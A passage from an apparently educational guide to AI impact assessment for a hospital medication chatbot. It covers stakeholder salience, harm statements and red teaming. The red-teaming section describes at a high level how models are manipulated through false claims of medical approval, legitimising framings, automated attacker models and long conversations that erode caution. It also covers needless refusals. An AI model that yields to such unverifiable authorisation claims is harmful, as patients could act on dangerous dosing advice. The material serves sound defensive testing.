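In the third step, the team sets objectives by writing down why it is involving people, what it expects to result, and how much influence they will have. Leslie and colleagues distinguish four levels of involvement. A team can inform people of its decisions, consult them on questions it has chosen, work with them as partners who help to set the agenda, or empower them to make decisions.

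The team then chooses a method that suits both the objective and the people. A method from a lower level cannot meet a higher-level objective, so a hospital that has promised to consult patients cannot keep that promise by sending a newsletter. People may also need transport, childcare, payment or an interpreter to take part.

The fifth and last step is implementation, in which the team carries out the plan and documents it. In the original proposal by Leslie and colleagues, the team would instead use the fifth step to take its earlier work back to stakeholders, revise it with them, and repeat this throughout design, development and deployment. Leslie and colleagues also told teams to aim for the deepest involvement their resources allow, while the Council of Europe says only that a team can consider involving people. A hospital would have to do more under the original proposal, but that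 proposal suits a chatbot better because the model and its users keep changing.

### Salience, and the trouble with ranking by influence

Few teams can interview everyone on the list. How a team defines salience (how much attention a stakeholder warrants) largely determines whom it will hear from.

*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) uses power, legitimacy and urgency to identify which stakeholders matter to a firm's managers. A patient who could die because of a misread answer has a legitimate and urgent claim on the hospital but no power over it. In The Consultation Institute's summary of the framework, such a person is a "dependent" stakeholder, while "definitive" stakeholders have all three attributes and require immediate attention. A regulator with an urgent, legitimate claim and power over the hospital would therefore take priority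 over the patient.

*AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* defines salience more broadly. Stakeholders are salient to the degree that the project could affect their legitimate interests, rights or vulnerabilities, that they can influence it, or that they have urgent claims on it. Vulnerability alone is enough to make a group salient. Leslie and colleagues also look for the people who are most affected, most vulnerable and least influential, treating a lack of power as a reason for attention. Their questions include which groups have the greatest needs, which are most and least powerful, and which have both a legally protected characteristic, such as a disability, and a vulnerability arising from their circumstances. The Council of Europe planned its own list of such questions, but the resources in its *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announcement cover only COBRA, so the older list remains useful.

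A simpler tool is a grid with influence on one axis and interest on the other. In *Stakeholder influence mapping*, a guide from 18F, a former US government digital team, staff draw the grid on a whiteboard and write in the names of people and groups. Users of such grids tend to concentrate on the "key players", who score high on both, which makes sense for a manager who wants to know who could block a project. An assessor looking for harm needs to concentrate mainly on people with little influence, because those with more can usually protect themselves.

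Reed, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing who is relevant to engage in environmental decision-making processes*, cite a review in which only 44% of stakeholder analyses considered marginalised groups. They add a third criterion, impact, which covers benefits and harms in both the short and the long term. If a team rates each criterion as high or low, there are eight possible combinations. Reed and colleagues would consider involving every group except those that score low on all three. Applied to the hospital, the ratings might look like this:

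| Group | Interest | Influence | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | High | High | Low |
| Hospital pharmacists | High | High | High |
| Family carers | High | Low | High |
| Patients who read the language poorly | Low | Low | High |
| People with no connection to the hospital | Low | Low | Low |

Without the last column, patients who read poorly look the same as people with no connection to the hospital. Their low interest may also be misleading. Reed and colleagues explain that affected people can seem uninterested because they lack information, are socially distant from decision-makers, or feel shut out by the language. A patient who ignores an email about a "digital medicines consultation" may not have understood it.

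Reed and colleagues also distinguish "power over" people from "power with" them. A landlord has power over a tenant farmer, while a farmers' union that persuades its members has power with them. A community interpreter whom families trust has no authority over the chatbot, but may have more influence on how people take their tablets than the manager who signed the contract.

Even with impact added, the team has to rate it before anyone has studied the users. If the team underestimates the impact on a group, that group drops out of the analysis, just as it would have on the old grid. When nobody knows how exposed a group is, the team should provisionally rate the impact as high.

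### What to learn about users

Assessors need to know what users understand about the subject and the system. A patient may not realise that "anticoagulant" and "blood thinner" mean the same thing, or may believe that a pharmacist is typing the replies.

A single reading level describes someone's language poorly. Bender stresses that pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar vary naturally within every language, and that programs often work worse for some varieties than for others. A patient may speak a language well, read it badly and use a regional word for a common symptom. He may also paste the chatbot's answer into a translation app and act on a translation that the hospital has never seen.

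People's circumstances include pain, tiredness, a shared telephone, and whether they have anyone to ask. One question in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* is whether people will have to act on an output quickly or will have time to evaluate it. Someone holding a tablet at bedtime, for example, has to decide soon. Assessors should also check guesses made during screening about unintended uses against what people actually ask.

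Interviews are the best way to learn how a person understood an answer and what they did next, and they can include carers who never typed a prompt. However, they are weak at finding rare problems. Interviews with 20 randomly chosen patients have an 88% chance of including at least one who has a misunderstanding that affects one patient in ten, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in 100. People also forget, and most dislike admitting mistakes such as giving their child the wrong dose.

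Usage logs cover far more conversations and preserve the actual wording. Suppose staff read a random sample of 400 conversations and find that 60, or 15%, are plainly about somebody else's medicines. Allowing for sampling error, that suggests about 4,600 to 7,400 of the 40,000 monthly conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because some carers write "I missed a tablet" on a patient's behalf. Logs do not show who read the output or what medicines anyone took. They also contain health details about people like Anna, so staff should read a sample with names removed where possible.

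The hospital already has complaints, and they can reveal serious harms that a small sample would miss. But people complain only if they notice a problem, blame the chatbot for it and know how to report it. Suppose 500 good readers and 500 poor readers run into trouble with an answer. If one in 50 of the good readers complains and one in 500 of the poor readers does, the hospital receives ten complaints from good readers and one from a poor reader. A manager who counted complaints would wrongly conclude that poor readers had fewer problems.

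### Consulting people or imagining them

Staff can also do the whole analysis themselves, by picturing each group and what might happen to it. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* accepts that low-stakes systems may need less outside involvement, though it recommends that every team consider it. The two approaches differ in what they cost, whom they cover and how they go wrong:

| | Staff imagine the groups | Staff consult the groups |
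|---|---|---|
| Cost | Five people for three hours, or 15 hours | Twenty interviews at three hours each with recruitment and notes, or 60 hours, plus payments and interpreters |
| Coverage | Any group that the staff can think of, including people they could never contact | The few people who agree to take part |
| Typical errors | Everyone on the team overlooks the same thing | Leading questions, unrepresentative volunteers, and pressure to agree with others |

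The hours are invented, but the ratio seems realistic. The errors on the left are harder to detect, because colleagues with similar training tend to confirm one another's mistakes. Those on the right depend partly on the method. An online survey is cheap, but it leaves out people without internet access, and the researchers have already decided which questions are important. Telephone interviews let people raise their own concerns, though some people rarely answer the phone. Home visits can build a connection, but they take a long time and some people find them intrusive. Focus groups may turn up something nobody expected, unless one confident participant dominates the discussion.

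It makes sense for a team to list likely impacts itself before consulting stakeholders. In *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) want teams to talk to stakeholders both to check the impacts they have already listed and to uncover others. The team can then focus its interviews on the groups it knows least about and could harm most. Red teams are unlikely to replace this consultation, since interviews suggest that they seldom consult users. If a team uses software to generate possible harms, people still need to check the results.

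The hospital can estimate how many groups it is still missing if the staff write their list before anyone sees the interviews. Suppose the staff name 12 groups and the interviews bring up 10, including eight of the staff's 12, or two-thirds. If the interviews found the same share of all groups, there would be 15 in total. The combined list has 14, so one would be missing. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, and it will be too low if some groups are hard for both staff and patients to think of.

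### The objection that consultation is extractive

A patient who gives up an afternoon to describe her mistakes may wonder what she gets in return. The hospital chose the questions, will keep the answers, and can decide as it likes. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* rates the agency of people in a consultation as low and describes them as sources of information "under narrow, highly controlled conditions". It also warns that engagement can serve mainly to make a project look legitimate. The Council of Europe's main reason for involving stakeholders is to improve the information available for the next stage of the assessment, which supports the concern that the patient gets little in return.

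Defenders of consultation can reply that good information protects people whether or not they have a vote. If one patient explains that she read "do not double the dose" as an instruction to double it, the hospital can reword the answer for everyone. This argument is strong only if the hospital does reword it. The benefit goes mostly to later patients, so there is good reason to pay the patient who helped.

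Another reply is to share the decisions. In a citizens' jury, 12 to 24 people spend two to seven days examining and discussing a question. The hospital could let a jury decide whether the telephone line stays open at night. However, a group this small cannot represent every kind of patient, and its members may persuade one another of a bad answer. The people most at risk from the chatbot, who are ill or read poorly, are also the least able to spare several days. A jury of healthy, fluent readers would have more power than a patient in an interview, but might know less about the harm.

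A more modest answer is to attach obligations to the consultation. The Council of Europe's criteria include giving participants information they can understand, publishing findings and plans where appropriate, and making particular people responsible for following up. The hospital could also write down beforehand which findings would make it change the chatbot or delay the release. If it cannot name any, the interviews will probably not affect what it does.

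Much of the disagreement is about why affected people should take part. Careful consultation can be enough if the purpose is to learn what they know, but not if they have a right to help decide. The hospital remains responsible for clinical safety and cannot reasonably put the correct dose of a blood thinner to a vote. Patients could share in other decisions, such as whether carers may see a full list of medicines or when the chatbot should hand a conversation to a pharmacist.

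### The hospital's stakeholder table

The team combines the screen's list with what it has learned from the staff exercise, the logs and the first interviews:

| Group | Role | Vulnerability and likely route to harm | Influence | How to learn more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who type their own questions | Users and recipients | They may be ill or tired and act at once, with nobody to check | Low | Logs, and interviews after discharge |
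| Patients who read the language poorly | Users and recipients | They may miss a "not" or a number, or rely on a faulty translation | Low | Interviews in person, with an interpreter |
| Family carers | Users or recipients | They may give a wrong dose because they misread an answer or do not know the patient's other medicines | Low | Questions at discharge, and logs that mention a relative |
| Patients whose medicines someone else manages, including children | Affected non-users | They take what the carer gives them and often cannot check it | Very low | Interviews with carers and, where possible, the patients |
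| Patients who cannot or will not use the chatbot | Affected non-users | They may lose access to advice if the hospital cuts its telephone line | Low | Telephone calls and letters |
| Hospital and community pharmacists | Recipients, when patients show them answers | They may have to correct a misunderstanding without seeing the whole conversation | High in the hospital, low outside it | Interviews, and records of patients' calls |
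| People named in prompts | Affected non-users | Others may disclose their illnesses or act on wrong advice about them | None | A sample of logs with names removed |
| Managers and the model's supplier | Decision-makers | They face little personal risk, but cost and deadlines affect their choices | High | Meetings and contracts |

Some people belong in more than one group. A carer who also takes medicines may ask about her own and those of the person she cares for in one conversation, and may then mistakenly apply an answer about one person's medicines to the other's.

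Pharmacists can tell the team about patients who never complain, because confused patients often phone them or come to the counter. A community pharmacist may see the consequences of a bad answer sooner than the hospital does, yet has no say in how the chatbot works. The team should therefore interview pharmacists outside the hospital as well as those who work there.

People named in prompts are the hardest to consult. If the hospital rang Anna to ask how she felt about appearing in its logs, the call would reveal that her neighbour had discussed her illness. So the team has to rely on staff to imagine her position, perhaps with help from a privacy officer and other patients who take lithium.

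## Turning the stakeholder list into specific, testable harms

According to the hospital's stakeholder table, patients who read the language poorly may miss a "not" or a number. That claim can't be tested because it doesn't specify which answer they misread or what they do next. A harm statement specifies both. To write one, assessors pair a group from the list with an output the system could produce, then trace the steps from that group's reading of the output to the harm.

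The same output can lead to different harm statements for different groups. A correct answer that says not to double a dose could lead someone who reads poorly to take two tablets, or a carer to apply the advice to the wrong person. A community pharmacist would probably come to no harm, so the team can leave that pairing of output and group blank. It also helps to keep the group fixed and vary the output, since someone who reads poorly may misread a correct answer, believe a wrong one, or give up on a long one and take nothing.

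### Filling in a RiskCard

A RiskCard is a structured record of one risk, which Derczynski and colleagues designed so that assessors could reuse it for different systems. It has eight fields, filled in here for the misread answer:

| Field | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Title | Misreading of a correct dosing answer |
| Description | A reader misunderstands a correct answer about how much medicine to take. People who read the language poorly are most at risk. |
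| Categorisation | Diminished health and well-being |
| Harm types (who suffers what) | Reader: physical. Provider: legal. |
| Harm references | The study in which many patients could repeat a label's instruction but not count out the pills |
| Actions required for harm | The reader relies on the answer, misreads it, and takes the wrong dose without checking |
| Sample prompt and output | A patient asks about a missed tablet, and the chatbot correctly tells him not to double the next dose |
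| Notes | A filter for harmful text would find nothing wrong with this output |

The field for required actions is the most useful one here, because it records how text leads to harm. In Derczynski and colleagues' card for hate speech, a publisher is at legal risk only after publishing the text without disavowing it. In their card for leaked system instructions, harm occurs only after an outsider extracts the instructions, recognises that they are genuine, and acts on them.

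The cards' other fields suit this case less well. Their categories come from two existing taxonomies, and the nearest entry in one of them covers "false or poor information", but the answer here is correct. The sample output should show harmful text, but this output looks harmless. The five kinds of people at risk are providers, developers, readers, publishers, and groups the text describes. A father who takes whatever his daughter puts in his pillbox may be none of these, so the hospital should add a sixth kind for people affected by a reader's actions.

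### Microsoft's sentence patterns

A RiskCard takes a while to complete. For a first draft, Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* offers four sentence patterns, which a team can fill in within minutes:

| Pattern | Form | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | If people use *a feature* for *its purpose*, *a stakeholder* could experience *a harm* | If patients use the dosing answers after missing a tablet, a poor reader could take too much and bleed |
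| Unintended use | If *a user* tries to use *a feature* for *something else*, *a stakeholder* could experience *a harm* | If a parent tries to work out a child's dose from an adult's prescription, the child could get too much |
| System error | If *a feature* fails during *a use*, *a stakeholder* could experience *a harm* | If the chatbot wrongly warns against combining two medicines, a patient could stop taking one he needs |
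| Misuse | *A malicious person* could use *a feature* to cause *a harm* to *a stakeholder* | An abusive partner could read saved conversations on a shared phone and expose a patient's illness |

A misread answer belongs under the pattern for intended use, which is easy to neglect because nothing has gone wrong with the product. None of the four patterns specifies how the harm happens. Someone who reads poorly could take too much because she missed a word, because a translation app dropped it, or because she trusted a friend over the chatbot, and each of these needs a different test. To write a harm statement, the team has to add the exact output and the reader's mistake.

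### AHA! and the problem of long lists

Working through every pair by hand is slow. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, describe a tool that automates much of it. The name stands for Anticipating Harms of AI, and the process has five steps:

1. The assessor describes the system and how people will use it.
2. The assessor lists problematic behaviours, such as wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant.
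3. A language model suggests stakeholders, and the assessor corrects the list.
4. The tool crosses stakeholders with behaviours in a grid and writes a vignette, a short unfinished story, for each cell. In one, the reader imagines being a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and completes a sentence containing "you may be harmed because".
5. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) or a language model complete the vignettes, and the assessor reviews the results.

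Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five hypothetical systems, for hiring, reviewing loan applications, moderating content, detecting toxic language in employees' emails, and diagnosing disease. Each system's grid had 16 behaviours. Ninety-eight crowd workers and GPT-3, a model from 2020, produced 4,113 examples of harm. The researchers classed only 7% of these as meaningless, though they had already rejected and replaced about 40% of the crowd's responses.

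The harms did vary sensibly with the system. The hiring and loan systems mostly produced lost opportunities, while the two systems that police language produced more legal and reputational harms. In most scenarios, the harms also varied with the kind of error. Telling people that an error happened repeatedly made no clear difference, possibly because the vignettes conveyed this only by changing "a post" to "posts".

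The crowd and GPT-3 came up with similar numbers of distinct harm types, but the types differed. GPT-3 tended to produce more harms to well-being and quality of service, and the crowd more legal, reputational and representational harms. For disease diagnosis, the crowd averaged 8.2 types per stakeholder, GPT-3 averaged 7.7, and the two combined averaged 11.0. Some of that gain must come from volume, since the combined set had six completions per vignette and each source alone had three. A fairer comparison would have been between three completions from each source and six from one source.

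All five systems sort cases into two classes, so a hospital would need different columns for a chatbot. These columns might include a wrong dose, a refusal, an overlong answer, and a correct answer that is easy to misread. The last is important because a grid that lists only faults leaves out harm from accurate text.

In interviews, nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company, thought up harms themselves, then looked through the tool's results. All nine found sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the content moderators, whose job is stressful. The specialists disagreed about when to use the tool. Some wanted it as a starting point for teams with no training, while others wanted teams to think for themselves first so they wouldn't just copy from the list. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using it mainly as a second check.

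Several of the specialists also worried that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them. With the eight groups in the hospital's table, 16 behaviours and six completions per cell, the tool would produce 768 statements. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each would need more than 25 hours to read them. After hundreds of statements like "the patient loses trust", a tired reader may well skim past the one that describes a fatal dose. One specialist thought the number of statements could be used to frighten executives into paying for more legal staff.

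### Crowds and questionnaires

In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) studied how much each extra crowd worker adds. They used a database of algorithms that US governments use for purposes such as detecting Medicare fraud and rating flood risk. Up to five crowd workers per algorithm had rated whether it could harm society and explained their answers. After the researchers filtered out poor explanations, 2,560 remained, covering 745 algorithms. They used software to find 53 topics in these explanations, then sorted the topics by hand into 21 groups.

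On average, one person's explanation covered about 3 topics, two people's together covered 5, and five people's covered 8.7. The best examples concern people indirectly affected by the technology. Crowd workers considering a tool that selects factories for inspection pointed out that employees could lose their jobs and health insurance if a factory were closed needlessly.

These figures overstate the number of harms, because the 21 topics include "positive", "neutral" and "environment". A rater who wrote that a tool was good for the environment would have added two topics without describing a harm. Most of the ratings were also favourable. The crowd missed some recognised problems, such as decisions that nobody can explain and harms for which nobody can trace responsibility. Barnett and Diakopoulos suggest that different questions might reveal some of these.

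The questions on an impact assessment form can strongly affect the assessment. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) put 38 students into teams, where each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. During an 80-minute class, each team worked on one of three forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half assessed a version that interviews job applicants.

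Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. The new worries often matched the wording of the form. Five students who had used Microsoft's form, and nobody else, now listed stereotyping among their top concerns. Several who had used the US form, the only one with a question about under-18s, mentioned children.

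Every team filled in a form, so the study cannot separate the effect of the forms from that of an hour's discussion. Discussion alone is less likely to explain why the answers matched the questions on the forms. That match suggests that a hospital whose form has no question about misreading will rarely hear about it. Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot also found the forms a poor fit because they could not name the product's end use.

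### Whether models find harms that people miss

More recent experiments suggest that language models can help. In *Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 24 AI practitioners without privacy expertise each assessed one of two products, a meeting assistant or a tool for choosing who sees a social media post. Half worked with a language model's suggestions and half with a written template. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which group had produced them. On a six-point scale, the risks identified by the model-assisted group averaged 5.1 for relevance and 5.5 for severity, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 for the template group.

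That is a large difference, but each assessment contained three risks, so the experiment measured the quality of those risks rather than how many the practitioners overlooked. An experienced pharmacist might gain less from such a tool than these novices did.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, came closer to measuring what people miss. In their program, a model plays various stakeholders, each of whom suggests others, and the simulated group then exchanges ideas about risks. The researchers compared the program's list for a companion chatbot with one drawn from 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had written from scratch. Eleven teams of young chatbot users from non-Western countries then brainstormed risks themselves, starting from one list or the other. Teams given the program's list identified more risks, particularly harms to society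 and harms from how people interact with chatbots. The researchers present the program as preparation for talking to affected people, not as a substitute.

*DisaBench* (2026) draws on work with disabled people to identify harms that standard safety tests leave out. In one example, a model tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. A filter for toxic language would pass this advice because it contains no abuse or dangerous chemistry, but someone who cooks without sight would spot the problem at once.

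### Whether predicted harms occur

A list can be long, novel and relevant and still be wrong about what will happen. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared risks that developers had described in the documentation of their models, risks from a repository of academic frameworks, and harms in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports. The table gives each category's share of the total:

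| Category | Developers | Researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers in particular seem to underestimate the harm people will do with a model on purpose. But these figures are each category's share of the risks, and nobody checked whether a risk predicted for a particular model later occurred. The developers' column also counts repeated text, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others.

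The low figure for overreliance could mean that researchers worry about it too much, or that it seldom reaches the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident reports are more likely to cover acute events that suit the media or the courts than slow or private harms. A patient who misreads a correct answer at home and soon recovers will rarely appear in a database.

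Other recent tests record how people or models judge a prediction. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ranks 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a new product. A language model chose its recommendations over a simpler system's in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% when the products were more recent. These results show that the incidents look relevant, but not that similar ones followed. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) likewise recorded which harms people and a model judged plausible for diagnosis and hiring systems.

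The hospital could run a better test with little effort by dating its list, putting it away, and comparing it a year later with complaints, near misses and the calls pharmacists received. A prediction might have been good even if the harm never appeared, because the hospital may have prevented it, so the team should also record which answers it changed.

### Duplicates, implausible items and what to test

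Software can remove many duplicates by measuring how similar sentences are, but Rao and colleagues found that this worked only partly and finished by hand, cutting 3,588 risks to 2,863. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two harms are the same. "A patient misreads the dose" and "a carer misreads the dose" differ by one word, but they involve different readers, and in the second case the person harmed may never see the answer. A practical rule is to merge two statements if the same test would settle both and the same change would fix both. Derczynski and colleagues allow overlapping cards that record different people's views of a harm or cover it at different levels of detail.

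To screen out implausible items, they require each card to have either a credible source or a clear scenario showing how the harm would happen. The second option matters for new technology, since nobody can cite a harm that has not happened yet. If the team cannot explain a step in the scenario, such as why a patient would believe an answer that contradicts the label on the box, it can set the statement aside until somebody can.

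Outsiders can also judge how plausible a harm is, though they may disagree. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), six or seven lay people rated each of 234 harm scenarios for severity, magnitude and plausibility. The ratings varied so much that the researchers collected more ratings for a smaller set of 18 scenarios. If pharmacists call a misreading far-fetched and patients call it ordinary, the hospital should keep the statement and test it.

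Suppose 60 statements remain and the hospital can test only 12. Some need no test because the remedy is easy and obvious, such as adding the emergency number to every answer about chest pain. The best candidates among the rest are those where the harm would be severe, the team doesn't know how often it would happen, and the result could change the wording or delay the release. A rough idea of severity is enough at this point because the team will rate it properly in the detailed impact analysis.

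The hospital could reserve four of the 12 places for statements from patients or carers, and one for a statement drawn at random from those it had rejected, so that it doesn't rely only on the team's guesses about likelihood. If the random one turns out to be a real problem, the team should review how it sorted the statements.

### The hospital's three harm statements

Three of the hospital's statements cover very different routes to a similar injury:

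- Manipulated answer: A patient who has missed two tablets of a blood thinner falsely tells the chatbot that his doctor has approved a double dose. The chatbot drops its usual warning and tells him to take it. He does, and has a serious bleed.
- Misread answer: The chatbot correctly tells a patient who reads the language poorly not to double her next dose of a blood thinner. She misses the word "not", takes two tablets and has a serious bleed.
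- Misapplied answer: The chatbot correctly tells a carer that she can take ibuprofen for her own back pain. She later gives some to her father, who takes a blood thinner, and he bleeds from the stomach.

The first patient is manipulating the chatbot, but not maliciously. He wants permission to catch up on his tablets. A team that applied Microsoft's misuse pattern literally would look only for malicious users. The conversation in the third statement may never mention the father.

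| Statement | How to test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated answer | A red team makes false claims of medical approval in many forms, and the team then asks patients whether they would follow any dangerous answer | The chatbot keeps its warning, or patients check with someone before acting |
| Misread answer | Poor readers see the correct answer and count out dummy tablets | Nearly all of them count out one tablet |
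| Misapplied answer | Carers read advice meant for themselves, then choose medicines for a fictional relative on a blood thinner | Nearly all of them leave out the ibuprofen or ask a pharmacist first |

The team should replace "nearly all" with a number before it sees any results. For a mistake that can kill, 95% correct may be far too low. The tests also can't measure the injury itself, since nobody will give a volunteer a real double dose. The team has to use clinical evidence about the particular medicine to link the extra tablet to the bleed, and that link will differ between a patient who doubles one dose and one who does so every week.

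## Red teaming: what it finds and what limits its search

A red team is well suited to testing the hospital's statement about a manipulated answer, in which a patient falsely claims that his doctor approved a double dose. Nobody knows in advance which false claims would work, so people or programs have to try many. The other two statements start from correct answers, and attacking the chatbot will reveal much less about them.

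### From brief to report

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, describe red teaming as a four-step process in which testers predict what could go wrong, plan tests, run them and suggest remedies. A written brief covers practical decisions, such as which version of the system to attack, which harms to look for, what the testers must not do and how much time they have.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in red teaming by hand at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes with different safety measures. The workers were told to "make the AI behave badly". Before each conversation, which usually lasted one to four turns, a worker wrote a short description of the plan. At each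 turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and people who later reviewed a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. The workers considered about 35% of their own attacks successful. Only the models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. The models are long out of date, but the workers' choices were used to train a program that scores replies for harmlessness, and Anthropic used that program to make later models safer.

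The choice of attackers affected what the exercise could find. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template, changing only a few words. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, only two were 65 or older and about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, so they would poorly represent a hospital's patients.

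When an exercise ends, the team reports each failure, with the conversation that produced it, to the people who can fix it. Somebody should then repeat the successful attacks on the repaired system. OpenAI does this with its models. For example, it checked that GPT-6 Astra resisted attacks from earlier rounds of testing.

### Automated attacks

In automated red teaming, one language model writes the attacks, the system under test replies, and another program judges the reply. The attacking model can then revise its wording and try again. An early demonstration, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), found offensive replies, leaked data and harms that developed over a conversation.

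Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes more recent methods, used to test Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. To see whether Fable 5.1 would help with cyberattacks, Anthropic gave an attacking model up to 400 calls per task, told it which requests the safeguards had blocked, and checked automatically whether it had reached a concrete goal. For longer conversations on other subjects, Anthropic's experts described a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user.

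Automation makes very large exercises possible. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed someone whose red-teaming competition had produced more than 2 million chats, far too many for people to read. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on experience at Microsoft, recommends automation to cover more of the possible risks but considers people crucial. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers, and 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

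A hospital could reasonably use both automated and human red teaming. A program could try thousands of versions of a false claim overnight. A pharmacist would try far fewer, but might notice that a polite and plausible answer recommended the usual dose for a patient who had mentioned kidney disease.

### The failures it exposes

The most obvious failure is unsafe compliance, in which a model helps with something it should refuse. Anthropic measures this with a standard set of harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. With no product instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them. In Anthropic's consumer app, where the model also receives instructions about safety, it did so for 99.53%. The instructions cut failures from about 53 per 1,000 requests to about 5. When it failed, the model often refused the explicit request but then gave related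 practical details. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the responses it counted as failures did discourage the user.

The hospital has good reason to test its chatbot with its own instructions in place, because the difference is so large that the supplier's figures for the model without them could be much too high or too low.

Refusals can also depend on wording. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model was somewhat more likely than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, to accept a framing that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic exercise. In a separate audit, it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This weakness is the reason for the hospital's statement about a manipulated answer.

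The opposite error is a needless refusal. A father whose toddler has swallowed some tablets may ask how many are dangerous, and a chatbot that mistakes this for a self-harm question could delay his call for help. Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless test requests when it ran without product instructions, and 0.34% of them in the consumer app. The app's safety instructions seem to have caused a few needless refusals, which a red team would have missed if it had counted only harmful answers.

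A third type of failure is leaked data. Workers in the 2022 exercise made 916 attempts to obtain personal information. The model invented some of the addresses it gave, and Ganguli and colleagues could not easily check other details, such as social security numbers. The automated attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* extracted private training data and found a chatbot giving out personal and hospital telephone numbers as its own. A patient who called such a number about chest pain would lose time, even if the number was real and already public.

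Bias is harder to find through attacks. Testers can easily record an insult, and discrimination and hate speech were the most common subjects in a sample of the 2022 attacks. But a model may also treat people differently without saying anything offensive. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models gave speakers of African-American English lower-status jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. No single answer would reveal this, so a tester has to ask the same question twice, changing only the dialect or the person described, and compare the answers over many pairs.

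Finally, a model can become less cautious over a long conversation. In Anthropic's tests, the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, though it still declined the most dangerous steps in several areas. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. Newer models may do better, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attacks much more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions. The hospital should still test long conversations, because an anxious patient may ask about the same missed tablet six times without trying to manipulate the model.

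### How instructions steer the search

Red teamers mostly look for what their instructions ask them to find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 on exercises by people and 190 on automated methods. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including their length, how narrowly they defined the subject, whether they gave examples, what expertise they required, and how much time they allowed (30 minutes in some exercises and two weeks in others).

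Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment with AI models as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including the one by Ganguli and colleagues, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed was about making a particular poison. The attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each set and tried them on five target models. Of the 22,500 resulting attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

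The attack success rate is the share of attempts that an evaluator, in this case another model, counts as successful. It varied with the instructions as follows:

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

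As instructions became more detailed, they succeeded steadily less often for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger triggers a model's safeguards, while a broad description may not. After they adjusted for the other features, short instructions did better than long ones, and medium-length ones still did worst.

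The evidence is stronger for the first row than for the others. Feffer and colleagues varied the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the only five original instructions, so those with examples may have worked better for some other reason. The same patterns appeared when a more capable commercial model replaced the attacker or the target. The experiment did not test human red teamers, who might ignore a definition that an AI attacker would follow closely.

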